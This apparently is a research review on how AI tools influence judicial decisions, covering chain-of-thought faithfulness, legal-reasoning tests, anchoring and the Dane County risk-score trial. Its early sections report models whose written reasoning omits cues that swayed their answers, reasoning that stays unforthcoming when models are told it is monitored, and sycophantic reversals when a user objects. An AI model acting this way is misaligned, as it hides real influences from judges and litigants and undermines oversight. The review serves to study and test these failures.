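Young (2026) recounts the early results in *Lie to Me*. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers and similar cues changed models' outputs without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a cue that had influenced its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

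Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of cue. The cues changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge the cue. The reasoning acknowledged the cue 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, compared with 79.4% when the cue presented the answer as stolen from the answer key.

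These percentages depend heavily on how researchers define an acknowledgment. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its 2025 result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition and possible changes to the model. Scoring the same answers with a second method, which began with a keyword search, raised the overall rate to 82.6%. For the professor cue, the rate was 97.3%, compared with 53.9% under the main method. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while the main method counted only reasoning that relied on the professor's view. Under both methods, every model sometimes left out a cue that had changed its answer.

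A judge may also see less than the researchers did, because reasoning models write their working separately from the final answer and some products show users only the answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the cue in about 87.5% of the workings but 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero, so a judge who read only its final answers would not have learned of the cue.

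Legal research tools often search a database and pass what they find to the model, so text that sways the model's answer may come from a retrieved document instead of the judge's question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether the source matters. They gave 15 open-weight models, several from 2026, information about a user's leanings and then a contested question, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The same information appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result.

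The answers followed the user's leanings in roughly half of all cases, however the model learned of them. But every model's reasoning less often mentioned the decision to follow them when the information came through the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The reasoning was also less open about this decision when the model had to infer the leanings from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated them. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make it more open.

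Gema and colleagues also calculated how often an influence goes unrecorded among all answers, not just among those that followed it:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records it)

If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning mentions it in 40% of those, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the cue with no mention of it in the reasoning. The figure for a legal tool could be higher or lower. The study used personal preferences, not statutes or precedents. A legal tool should follow a relevant precedent that it retrieves, but irrelevant material in the same file could also influence its answer, and its written reasons are less likely to reveal that influence than if the judge had typed the material.

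Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the cue test is too harsh because it mistakes incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. A model's calculation involves a vast number of small influences, and any explanation in ordinary sentences has to omit most of them. On questions that required several steps, many explanations that failed the cue test passed other tests of faithfulness, over half of them in some models. Giving models more computation when they answered also made them mention the cue much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

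Zaman and Srivastava also found that a cue can influence a model's answer through its written reasoning without being mentioned there. In the court example, the retired judge's opinion might lead a model to write a paragraph stressing how late the claim was, and that paragraph might then lead it to recommend "dismiss". The paragraph would be a real cause of the recommendation, not a rationalisation. But the claimant would still have lost because of an unmentioned opinion, with no chance to object to it, so an incomplete explanation can harm contestability as much as an unfaithful one.

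### Changing the law and keeping the facts

Cue tests mostly use academic or political questions. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, designed one for legal reasoning. They gave seven open-weight models the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private and family life. They then gave the same facts but asked about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. If prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent, for example, a model that applied the law should find a possible violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

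When told to name the authority they relied on, the models named the right one in 66.7 to 100% of their answers across four types of legal task. But in the human rights cases, switching the article changed the verdict only 31.0 to 58.6% of the time. Rewording the question without changing its meaning changed the verdict 13.8 to 23.3% of the time in the five models tested this way. Switching the article therefore had some effect beyond that of rewording, but much less than the citations suggest.

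An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the state may have violated both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the two correct answers differed. The clearest results came from confidentiality agreements, where the models had to say whether a contract contained a particular obligation. A model that read the contract correctly would have changed its verdict every time, but the six models tested did so in only 50.0 to 66.7% of cases. With only 12 such cases per model, the exact percentages are unreliable.

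In a third task, the models had to choose the correct holding, or legal ruling, from five options. When the researchers replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe", the models' choice changed at most 21.7% of the time. This result is weaker evidence against the models, because the surrounding text still described the legal point and a good lawyer might choose the same holding without seeing the name.

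The experiment used 30 cases per model for each comparison. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and none was a leading commercial system. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, did best at recognising whether a US Supreme Court opinion concerned one subject or another, changing its verdict in 76.7% of cases, but it did so in only 40.0% of the human rights cases. A model built for legal reasoning did no better overall than the general ones. A judge who sees the right article in a draft can conclude that the model found a relevant rule, but not that the rule determined the result.

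### What moves a model's rulings

Experiments can also measure what influences a model's rulings without relying on the reasons it gives. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already used with 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, as with law students in the earlier experiment. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Changing GPT-4o's instructions did not make it behave more like the judges.

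This is good evidence about one model and one case. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Posner and Saran did not test a newer model. Other irrelevant facts may matter more than sympathy. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models from 2025 set compensation in an employment discrimination case. Average awards were about 1.6 to 3 times as high when the employer was a prestigious company. The experiment used a single scenario with ten valid answers per version, and awards from the same model varied widely, so the result is only a reason to test further.

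In their simulated contests, with models as both advocates and judges, Suttle and Lillis studied an influence that every court has to deal with, the quality of the lawyers. They defined persuadability for two advocates as:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the number of contests each advocate wins, and n is the number of contests between them. If one wins 65 of 100 and the other 35, p is 30/200, or 0.15, so the stronger advocate's win rate is 15 percentage points above 50%. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won 58 to 71% of the time, depending on the judging model.

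A low score isn't always good, since a model that chose winners at random would score zero. GPT-5-nano, on its lowest reasoning setting, was among the least persuadable models in these contests, but its decision changed in 57.8% of trials when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure was 11 to 18%. Even the best of these models were therefore influenced by the order of the parties, which has no legal significance. The trials used appeals where judges had disagreed, and paired the strongest advocate with the weakest. Decisions in easier cases would probably be more stable.

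A judge should be persuaded by a better legal point but not by smoother prose, so whether persuadability is a fault depends on its cause. To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis used the same advocate model on both sides and gave only one side a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. That side won more often in all eight match-ups, by margins ranging from slight to 68% against 32%, so legal content has some effect.

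However, legal content doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Two law graduates compared arguments from the same contests, and both rated GPT-5.1's the best, as the judging models did. The models consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated them the worst. The models may have been responding to features that lawyers don't value, though the graduates are an unreliable standard because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

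A model's answer can also depend on the form of the conversation. In a separate experiment, Suttle and Lillis let each model decide a case and then showed it an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger allowance for reasoning, departed from its original answer 11% of the time when it saw the argument in a fresh conversation and 55% of the time when the argument came as a reply to that answer. The researchers attribute the difference to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that models acquire in training. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such jump. A judge who tests a chatbot's conclusion by arguing against it may therefore get a new conclusion, with new reasons, simply because the judge objected.

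Suttle and Lillis noticed that a model's last line occasionally named a different winner than the reasoning above it supported. A careful reader can catch that error, but the influence of the order of the parties is much harder to detect, because a justification written in legal terms need not mention it.

These contests used the newest models of any of the legal experiments, mostly from 2025. Companies replace models quickly, and each new one needs its own tests. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before the follow-up trials, for example, so the researchers had to use its successor.

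### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, it calculates large sets of numbers called activations. Working out what these represent could in principle reveal an influence on the answer that the written reasons omit, and researchers are trying to do this. Researchers need access to the model's internal values, which companies don't normally give to customers, so most independent work uses open-weight models.

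Sadhu and colleagues looked for the point in a model's written reasoning at which its verdict was settled. At the end of each sentence, they used the model's activations to estimate which verdict it favoured. They counted the verdict as settled from the first sentence after which this estimate stayed the same. If the verdict of "violation" was settled before the model first named Article 8, the citation would look like a justification added afterwards.

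That never happened, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the instructions required the models to name an authority, and they usually did so in their first sentence, before the method could take its first reading. In the first set of human rights cases, only 20.0 to 70.0% of the reasoning mentioned the article again after the verdict had settled. This doesn't prove that the models had stopped using the article, since a model could still use it without repeating its name.

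In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help anyone understand ordinary model behaviour. They first collected odd answers and found their causes by experiment. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error only once in 30, which showed that the misleading names had caused the mistake.

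The researchers then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the change would alter the behaviour. Sometimes it also had one of three tools that turn activations into readable descriptions. None of the tools improved its predictions for either model studied, Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B, and this did not change when the researchers used different predicting models or adjusted the tools. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For one of the tools, Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement of cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that did alter the behaviour.

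The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. So they may be useful for auditing a system before a court adopts it, even though they add little to an explanation of a particular answer. The experiment was also limited because the tools could only read activations, not change them. One method that does change them is activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal values from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. This gives direct evidence of cause and effect.

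Patching might show, for instance, that the part of a model's internal state associated with Article 8 affected the verdict. Sadhu and colleagues name patching as the next step for their work but did not carry it out. Even a positive result would not be enough to explain a judgment to a court, because it would not show that the model had interpreted the article correctly or given it proper weight against everything else in the file.

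Karvonen and colleagues had more success by training models to predict how a change to the prompt would alter their own answers, and the improvement carried over to new types of question. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. A model that could reliably answer "Would you still dismiss this claim if it were in time?" would be useful to a judge, but changing that fact in the prompt and running it again is currently more dependable.

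### Checking a single recommendation

A judge can check the reasons in a draft against the law and the record without knowing anything about the model. If the draft recommends dismissing a claim because the claimant sued two months late, the judge can compare the dates with the file and the time limit with the statute.

This check needs a competent reader. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the qualifying examination for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models could search a large collection of legal sources. They scored satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, but none passed the written part, which required a judgment on a set of facts. The weaknesses included wrong citations and faulty argument. When other models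 graded the work, their grades often differed from those of the official examiners. Later models, which the study did not test, may write better judgments, but a court would need evidence of that before it let one model check another's reasons.

Checking a model's written reasons against the law and the record works best when the law gives one answer. It helps much less when the outcome depends on weighing interests, because opposite conclusions can both pass the check, as they did with the commercial speech question. In those cases it matters more what led the model to its conclusion, and only an experiment can begin to show that.

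For the late claim, a court's technical staff could run the original file through the tool 30 times, then do the same with a version in which the claimant sued in time. If the number of runs recommending dismissal fell from 27 to 25, the date made little difference, but if it fell from 27 to 3, the date made a large difference. Such tests need not be expensive. Karvonen and colleagues spent about one to two dollars on each investigation, which involved 5 to 15 different changes.

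The staff would have to change every mention of the date, or the file would contradict itself. If the file contains a second ground for dismissal, removing the first may leave the recommendation unchanged even though the first would also have been enough on its own, so the staff would have to remove each ground separately and then both together. They would also need to know the exact model, settings and documents behind the draft, and the supplier would have to keep that model available. Even then, the test would show only how the model usually responds to such a file, because nobody can rerun the random choices that produced the judge's draft.

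## How can AI shape a decision that a judge still makes?

AI can change a judge's decision by supplying a number or draft to start from, by selecting what the judge reads, by giving one consideration more weight, or by making one choice safer for the judge personally. The effect may also depend on whether the judge sees the output before or after forming a view of the case.

An output influences a decision if the judge would have decided differently without it. The influence can be good. If a judge is about to dismiss a claim as late, and a research tool correctly finds a statute that extends the time limit, the tool has changed the judge's mind for the better. Whether influence helps or harms depends on who was right to begin with:

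| | Judge alone would be right | Judge alone would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Nothing to change | Following it corrects an error |
| **Output is wrong** | Following it causes an error | The judge errs with or without it |

Adoption when wrong is the share of a tool's wrong outputs that the judge accepts. It covers the whole bottom row, so it includes mistakes the judge would have made without the tool. If a judge accepts 30 of 100 wrong outputs but would have made 10 of those mistakes anyway, the tool caused the other 20.

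Agreement with a tool is also poor evidence of influence. RisCanvi rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that officials who use it disagree with its ratings only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rated high risk went on to reoffend. These figures don't establish blind deference, because the 18% covers only the high ratings while the 3.2% covers all of them, and officials may have reached many of the same ratings on their own. To separate influence from agreement, researchers have to compare decisions on the same material with different outputs from the tool, or with and without its output.

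### A number or a draft to start from

When anchoring moves a decision towards a figure, it is usually hard to tell whether the move is a mistake, because the figure may be informative. For example, a prosecutor who asks for nine months probably knows what sentences are typical.

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) used arbitrary numbers to study anchoring in court in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*. Englich (2006) describes the experiments in her review, *Blind or Biased?* In one, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read a file about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for three or nine months on probation and were clearly told the number was random. They said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. In another experiment, junior lawyers produced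 the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. Afterwards, 79% of these lawyers said the number was irrelevant to their decision.

In both experiments, people who saw the higher number gave longer sentences. The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* reports averages of about 4 and 6 months for the judges and prosecutors, and about 5 and 8 for the junior lawyers. It labels the second pair as years, but Englich's account shows they are months. A six-month difference between two meaningless numbers changed the average sentence by two to three months.

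If a number still has this effect on people who know it is random, labelling an AI tool's figure "advisory only" is unlikely to stop it from influencing a judge. The number doesn't have to come from an authority either. In an earlier experiment that Englich describes, experienced trial judges moved towards a sentence proposed by a first-year computer science student.

More than one laboratory has found the anchoring effect. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. In studies that included a group with no anchor, the average effect was d = 0.58, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, about 72% of people who see a high anchor would give a higher figure than the average person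 who sees none. The true effect may be smaller, because there is some evidence that studies with weak results went unpublished. The paper also found preliminary signs that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor affect its strength. Englich, by contrast, reports that experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers but felt more certain of their answers.

How a person encounters the number probably matters too. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger analysis covering all kinds of judgments, found a large effect on average, but a smaller one or none when the number was present but people didn't have to compare anything with it. A figure in the corner of a screen may therefore have little effect. A draft award that proposes a sum for an arbitrator to accept or amend is more worrying, because the arbitrator has to judge that sum before choosing another.

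Small features of a form or a case list can also affect numerical decisions. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) gave hypothetical cases to more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges imposed shorter sentences when they set them in months rather than years, and awarded more compensation when they learned of a legal cap on awards. The order of criminal cases also changed their sentences. None of these experiments involved AI, but designers of court software choose the units on a form and the order of a case list, and they may not realise that these choices can affect sentences.

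Psychologists disagree about how anchoring works. One theory is that people first consider whether the anchor could be right, which brings supporting facts to mind. A judge who considers nine months thinks of the eleven earlier thefts and still has them in mind when choosing a sentence. On this theory, a draft that gives reasons for its figure should influence the judge more than a bare figure, because it supplies supporting facts. A rival theory is that the anchor changes only how people use the scale. The judge thinks no worse of the defendant, but six months now seems a shorter sentence. The reasons in a draft would then add little to the effect of its figure. The experiments with judges used bare numbers, so they don't show how strongly a full draft affects a ruling.

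Anchoring can also have a good effect. In Englich's research programme, judges who received the same shoplifting file reached outcomes ranging from acquittal to fifteen months in prison. A tool that gave them all the same sensible figure would bring their sentences closer together, which would be fairer to defendants. But a bad figure would influence judges just as much. If a model set a higher award because the employer was prestigious, as in Liu's experiment, a judge who started from that figure could carry part of the difference into the ruling.

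### Text that nobody checked

Errors in a draft can also end up in a ruling because nobody checks for them. This kind of automation bias is well documented in medicine and aviation. In one experiment that Agudo and colleagues cite, prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when a support system wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for a patient. They describe the evidence from the justice system as less consistent. It comes mostly from risk scores, but two incidents involving court rulings concern written text.

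In 2025, two American federal judges confirmed that AI had been used to prepare orders they had issued and that the orders contained errors. Both withdrew their orders. The errors don't prove that AI changed who won, since a judge can reach the same result without a false citation.

Less is certain about the second incident, in Quebec. Global News recounts a report by the newspaper La Presse that a judge's decision cited case law that did not exist. The report raised the possibility that the judge had used generative AI, which is AI that produces new content, such as a language model writing text. These models are known to invent cases, so the suspicion is reasonable but unconfirmed. The episode made the Quebec courts feel that rules were urgent, and they later issued joint guidelines on generative AI.

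In the American cases, judges issued orders containing AI-assisted text from their staff. A judge's signature identifies who is responsible for an order, but it does not prove that anyone checked the authorities cited. A clerk may expect the judge to check a draft, while the judge assumes the clerk already has. The errors that come to light are also likely to be the easiest to detect. A simple search can expose an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to notice that its holding has been misdescribed. The number of known incidents is therefore a poor guide to how often unchecked errors reach a ruling.

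### What the judge reads

Summaries, search results and highlighting direct a judge's attention to some material and away from the rest. Suppose a witness identified the defendant at night from 60 metres away, and an AI summary of the 40-page statement includes the identification but omits the distance. A judge who checked every sentence of the summary against the statement could catch a wrong figure but could still miss the omission.

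*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) is the best experiment on this kind of help, and its results were reassuring. It randomly assigned 206 students from nine US law schools to read three complaints, the documents that begin a civil lawsuit, under one of four conditions. They had no AI help, a one-sentence summary of each complaint, highlighting, or both. The highlighting was darkest on the words that had most influenced the model when it wrote its summary. The students answered factual questions about each complaint and rated whether the claimant should win.

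| | No AI | Highlighting only |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for all three complaints | 22 min 18 s | 15 min 41 s |

Highlighting alone reduced the time by about 30%. The summary alone made no measurable difference, and students who had both saved less time than those who had only highlighting. All the groups answered the factual questions about equally well, with average scores between 85.4% and 87.7%. They also rated the claimants' cases similarly and were about as likely to read to the end of each document.

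Highlighting can speed up reading with no detectable change in judgment, at least when the output is good. Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints for which two lawyers had both rated the model's summary ready to publish, which was true of 58 out of 100 randomly chosen complaints. The students also had the full text beside the questions throughout. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the most dangerous kinds of selection, when a summary is misleading or the reader never opens the original. The check for equal accuracy was designed to rule out a medium-sized difference, so it could have missed smaller ones. Two of the four authors worked at Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool, though the universities had a contract guaranteeing academic freedom.

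Highlighting may also affect how much people trust a summary. In an earlier test by some of the same researchers, two legally trained employees reviewed summaries 44% faster with this highlighting and said they trusted them more. That trust is useful if the summaries are right. A harder experiment would omit a decisive fact from some participants' summaries and compare their rulings with those of participants whose summaries included it.

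### Advice before or after a first judgment

Many support systems show their assessment first and then ask an official to confirm or change it, so the official never records an independent view. Agudo and colleagues tested whether the order matters. They recruited 150 lay people in Spain, who each read three criminal cases online. Each case had seven witness statements, which either all suggested guilt or all suggested innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

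One group saw the AI rating before giving a personal judgment, and the other judged first. Both groups chose a high, medium or low probability of guilt, and the researchers counted an answer as accurate if it matched the statements.

| | AI wrong: accurate in that case | AI correct: accurate in both cases |
|---|---|---|
| Judged before seeing the rating | 66.2% | 35.1% |
| Judged after seeing the rating | 36.8% | 63.2% |

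The table shows that a wrong rating cut the share of accurate judgments by nearly half, while correct ratings made people much more accurate. The two columns can't be compared directly, because being accurate in two cases is harder than in one.

The benefit did not last in a second experiment, in which 260 Spanish-speaking lay people rated the probability of guilt in nine cases from 0 (low) to 100 (high). The AI rating was wrong in three of the cases. The researchers removed the more ambiguous witness statements, so people could easily have resolved every case alone. When the statements suggested innocence but the AI rating suggested guilt, people who had seen the rating gave an average of 28.2, compared with 18.1 among those who judged first. When the statements suggested guilt but the AI rating suggested innocence, the averages were 70.8 and 79.8. Wrong ratings still shifted judgments by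 about 10 points, while correct ratings made no significant difference.

Both experiments also had a step in which participants confirmed or changed the AI rating while it was on the screen. In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 accepted the wrong rating. Adoption when wrong was thus just 16.7%, which suggests that people resisted the error fairly well. But many of those who rejected it did not choose the accurate answer:

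| Decision with the wrong rating on screen | Saw the rating first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the wrong rating | 15 | 10 |
| Chose "medium" | 35 | 32 |
| Chose the accurate answer | 26 | 32 |
| **Total** | **76** | **74** |

Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were accurate before they saw the wrong rating, and only 32 were accurate afterwards. Giving their own view first did not protect their final decision. Many ended at "medium", which the "adoption when wrong" measure doesn't count as a failure. Similarly, a judge could reject an AI tool's conclusion that a witness lied and still have a doubt about the witness that the evidence doesn't support.

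Some other experiments have found less influence. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, saw a computer program's prediction, and could then revise their own. They did so in only a minority of cases. The researchers had told them that the program was right 68% of the time, so they had good reason to be cautious, and they had already committed to an answer.

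Advice can change a prediction only when the two differ, so a low rate of change doesn't always mean that the advice is weak. Suppose a program disagrees with a person on 20 of 100 predictions and the person switches on 5 of those 20. The advice has changed 5% of all predictions, but 25% of those it could have changed. Neither percentage measures whether the changes improved the predictions.

Agudo and colleagues justify using lay people by citing earlier work that found no difference between them and professionals. Judges may still react differently, because they have legal training, hear from lawyers on both sides and usually have to give reasons. The timing experiments are nevertheless good evidence that a human reviewer can reject a wrong output and still be affected by it. Whether requiring reviewers to decide first would remedy this is a separate question.

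### A score that makes risk weigh more

A risk score may also change how much weight the judge gives to risk. When deciding bail, the judge has to consider the chance of a new arrest, but also the defendant's liberty, job and family, and the fact that no court has yet found the defendant guilty. The score puts a number only on the chance of a new arrest.

The threshold for restricting a defendant, 1/(1 + c), shows how this could work. If the judge considers a preventable arrest and a needless restriction equally harmful, c is 1 and the threshold is 50%, so the judge doesn't restrict Daniel, who has a 45% chance of a new arrest. If seeing the score makes the judge treat an arrest as one and a half times as bad as a needless restriction, the threshold drops to 1/2.5, or 40%, and the judge restricts him. Daniel's estimated risk is still 45%, but the score has changed how the judge weighs the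 two harms, a value judgment it was never meant to affect.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) describes an online experiment in which 2,140 lay people made simulated decisions in two areas of government, one of them the release of defendants before trial. Those who saw risk assessments gave more weight to risk. Government Technology reports that they did not seem to realise their thinking had shifted.

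Green and Chen warn that this shift could widen racial disparities. If police records give Black defendants higher scores on average, a judge who gives more weight to risk will restrict more Black defendants, even if each score accurately predicts arrest. Uneven trust in the tool can add to the problem. Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which participants followed the algorithm more when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one.

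Giving risk more weight isn't always a mistake, since a legislature might adopt an instrument for that purpose if it thinks judges pay too little attention to public safety. Green and Chen object that the shift can happen without anyone choosing it. A county could buy a tool to make predictions more accurate and end up with a stricter bail policy that no official approved.

The participants were lay people, and an experienced judge may have more settled views about how to balance liberty against risk. The experiment is still a good reason to doubt that better predictions automatically lead to better decisions. A court that checked only the tool's accuracy would miss a change in judges' priorities.

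### A recommendation that protects the judge

A recommendation can also affect a decision by changing what happens to the judge if the decision turns out badly. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a serious crime, the public can see the mistake and may blame the judge, whereas nobody can observe the mistake of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble. A judge who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to detain defendants.

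An AI recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing the judge's opinion of the defendant. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 5% chance of committing a serious crime if released, and that the resulting criticism would do the judge 100 units of harm. The expected harm to the judge from release is then 5 units. If jailing the defendant would cause the judge only 3 units of discomfort, the judge has a selfish reason to choose jail. Now suppose an approved tool recommends release. If the judge can say "I followed the recommendation", criticism might do only 40 units of harm, so the expected harm from release drops to 2 units and release becomes the easier choice. A recommendation to detain makes release harder to choose, because a judge who ignores it and turns out to be wrong could face more criticism than if there had been no recommendation.

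This kind of cover is useful when fear of criticism would otherwise keep a harmless person in jail, but it does harm when it lets a judge follow a bad recommendation without thinking. How well it protects the judge also depends on whom people blame. Agudo and colleagues observe that when an automated system makes an error, people tend to blame the human who failed to catch it. Quebec's guidelines don't allow judges to blame the tool for errors in their rulings: "No error can be attributed to the tool used."

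Procedures can discourage disagreement even if nobody ever criticises the decision. When an official changes a RisCanvi rating, a different person has to approve the change. This requirement is a sensible safeguard against careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the rating easier than changing it. That could partly explain why officials very rarely disagree, as could their actual agreement with the ratings and their trust in the system.

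Online experiments are a poor way to study whether a recommendation gives judges cover from criticism, because a volunteer who wrongly releases an imaginary defendant won't face bad press or lose an election. The clearest test would compare real decisions about defendants with the same score and similar records, only some of whom were recommended for release. The judges would then have the same information about both groups, so a difference in release rates would have to come from the recommendation itself. To fully separate the effect of cover from that of trust in the advice, researchers would also need to know how much criticism each judge had reason to fear.

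## What happened when real judges were given AI?

Risk scores have changed real judges' decisions only slightly, and the one randomised trial found no clear improvement in accuracy. In Pakistan, courts where more judges had learned to use a language model closed more cases, but the study's main results do not cover whether the model changed who won.

### The trial in Dane County

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the tool. Imai and colleagues describe such a trial of the PSA, which researchers ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases, the judge at the defendant's first hearing received a printout of the scores, the criminal history and age behind them, and a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond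 (release on a signed promise to return). In odd-numbered cases, the judge received no printout. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first 12 months of the trial and followed each for a year.

| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
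|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Smaller cash bail (up to about $1,000) | 132 (14.0%) | 130 (13.7%) |
| Larger cash bail | 106 (11.2%) | 113 (11.9%) |
| Missed a hearing | 276 (29.3%) | 282 (29.7%) |
| New criminal activity | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |
| New violent criminal activity | 49 (5.2%) | 60 (6.3%) |

The PSA made almost no difference to how often the judge required cash bail or to what defendants did afterwards. It may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but the evidence is weak because only about one defendant in five was a woman.

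Similar totals can hide changes in who received cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation. They could do this for both groups because court staff calculated the PSA in every case, even when the judge never saw it.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended cash bail, and the judge required it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
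| PSA recommended a signature bond, and the judge gave one | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| All cases in which they agreed | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

Seeing the PSA increased the judge's agreement with its recommendations by 5.6 percentage points. The standard error, a measure of how much such a figure varies by chance, was 2.0 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The judge required cash bail more often when the PSA recommended it and less often when it did not. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the number of signature bonds stayed the same.

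According to the counts, judges' decisions matched the PSA in 70% of the cases in which the judge had not seen it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report this as the rate at which judges who received the PSA followed it.

### Agreement and influence

An agreement rate measures a tool's influence only when there is a comparison with decisions made without it. Suppose three courts each decide 100 cases without a tool and 100 similar cases with one:

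| | Court A | Court B | Court C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the tool when judges do not see it | 75 | 50 | 90 |
| Decisions that match the tool when judges see it | 75 | 75 | 75 |

All three courts agree with the tool 75% of the time once they have it. In Court A, the tool has no overall effect. In Court B, it moves 25 decisions towards its recommendations, and in Court C it moves 15 away from them, perhaps because the judges distrust it. Even this comparison gives only the net effect, so the tool in Court A might have moved ten decisions towards its recommendations and ten others away from them.

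A judge's explanation of a decision is also uncertain evidence of a tool's influence. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing where the prosecution asked for $300 cash bail and the defence for a signature bond. The official called it a close call, ordered a signature bond and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". The assessment may have determined his decision, or it may have supported a choice he was already about to make.

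In Dane County, the rise in agreement is good evidence that the PSA influenced some decisions. Whether those decisions improved is harder to establish.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Court records show how released defendants behaved, but not how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes become known. It also applies to defendants who pay cash bail and go free, since nobody can observe how they would have behaved on a signature bond.

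Researchers can't safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have jailed them for a reason the score omits, such as a threat to a witness.

Ben-Michael and colleagues consider two kinds of error. A judge can give a signature bond to someone who then misses a hearing or commits a crime, or can require cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. The records show every error of the first kind but none of the second. Randomisation still lets them calculate how much the PSA changed the number of unnecessary cash bail orders.

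The calculation works because chance formed the two groups, so about the same share of each would cause no trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people receives either a signature bond, which is a visible correct decision, or unnecessary cash bail, which is an invisible error. If the visible share goes up by one percentage point, the invisible share must go down by one:

change in unnecessary cash bail = −(change in correct signature bonds)

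The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new criminal activity can illustrate this:

| Share of all cases in the group | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
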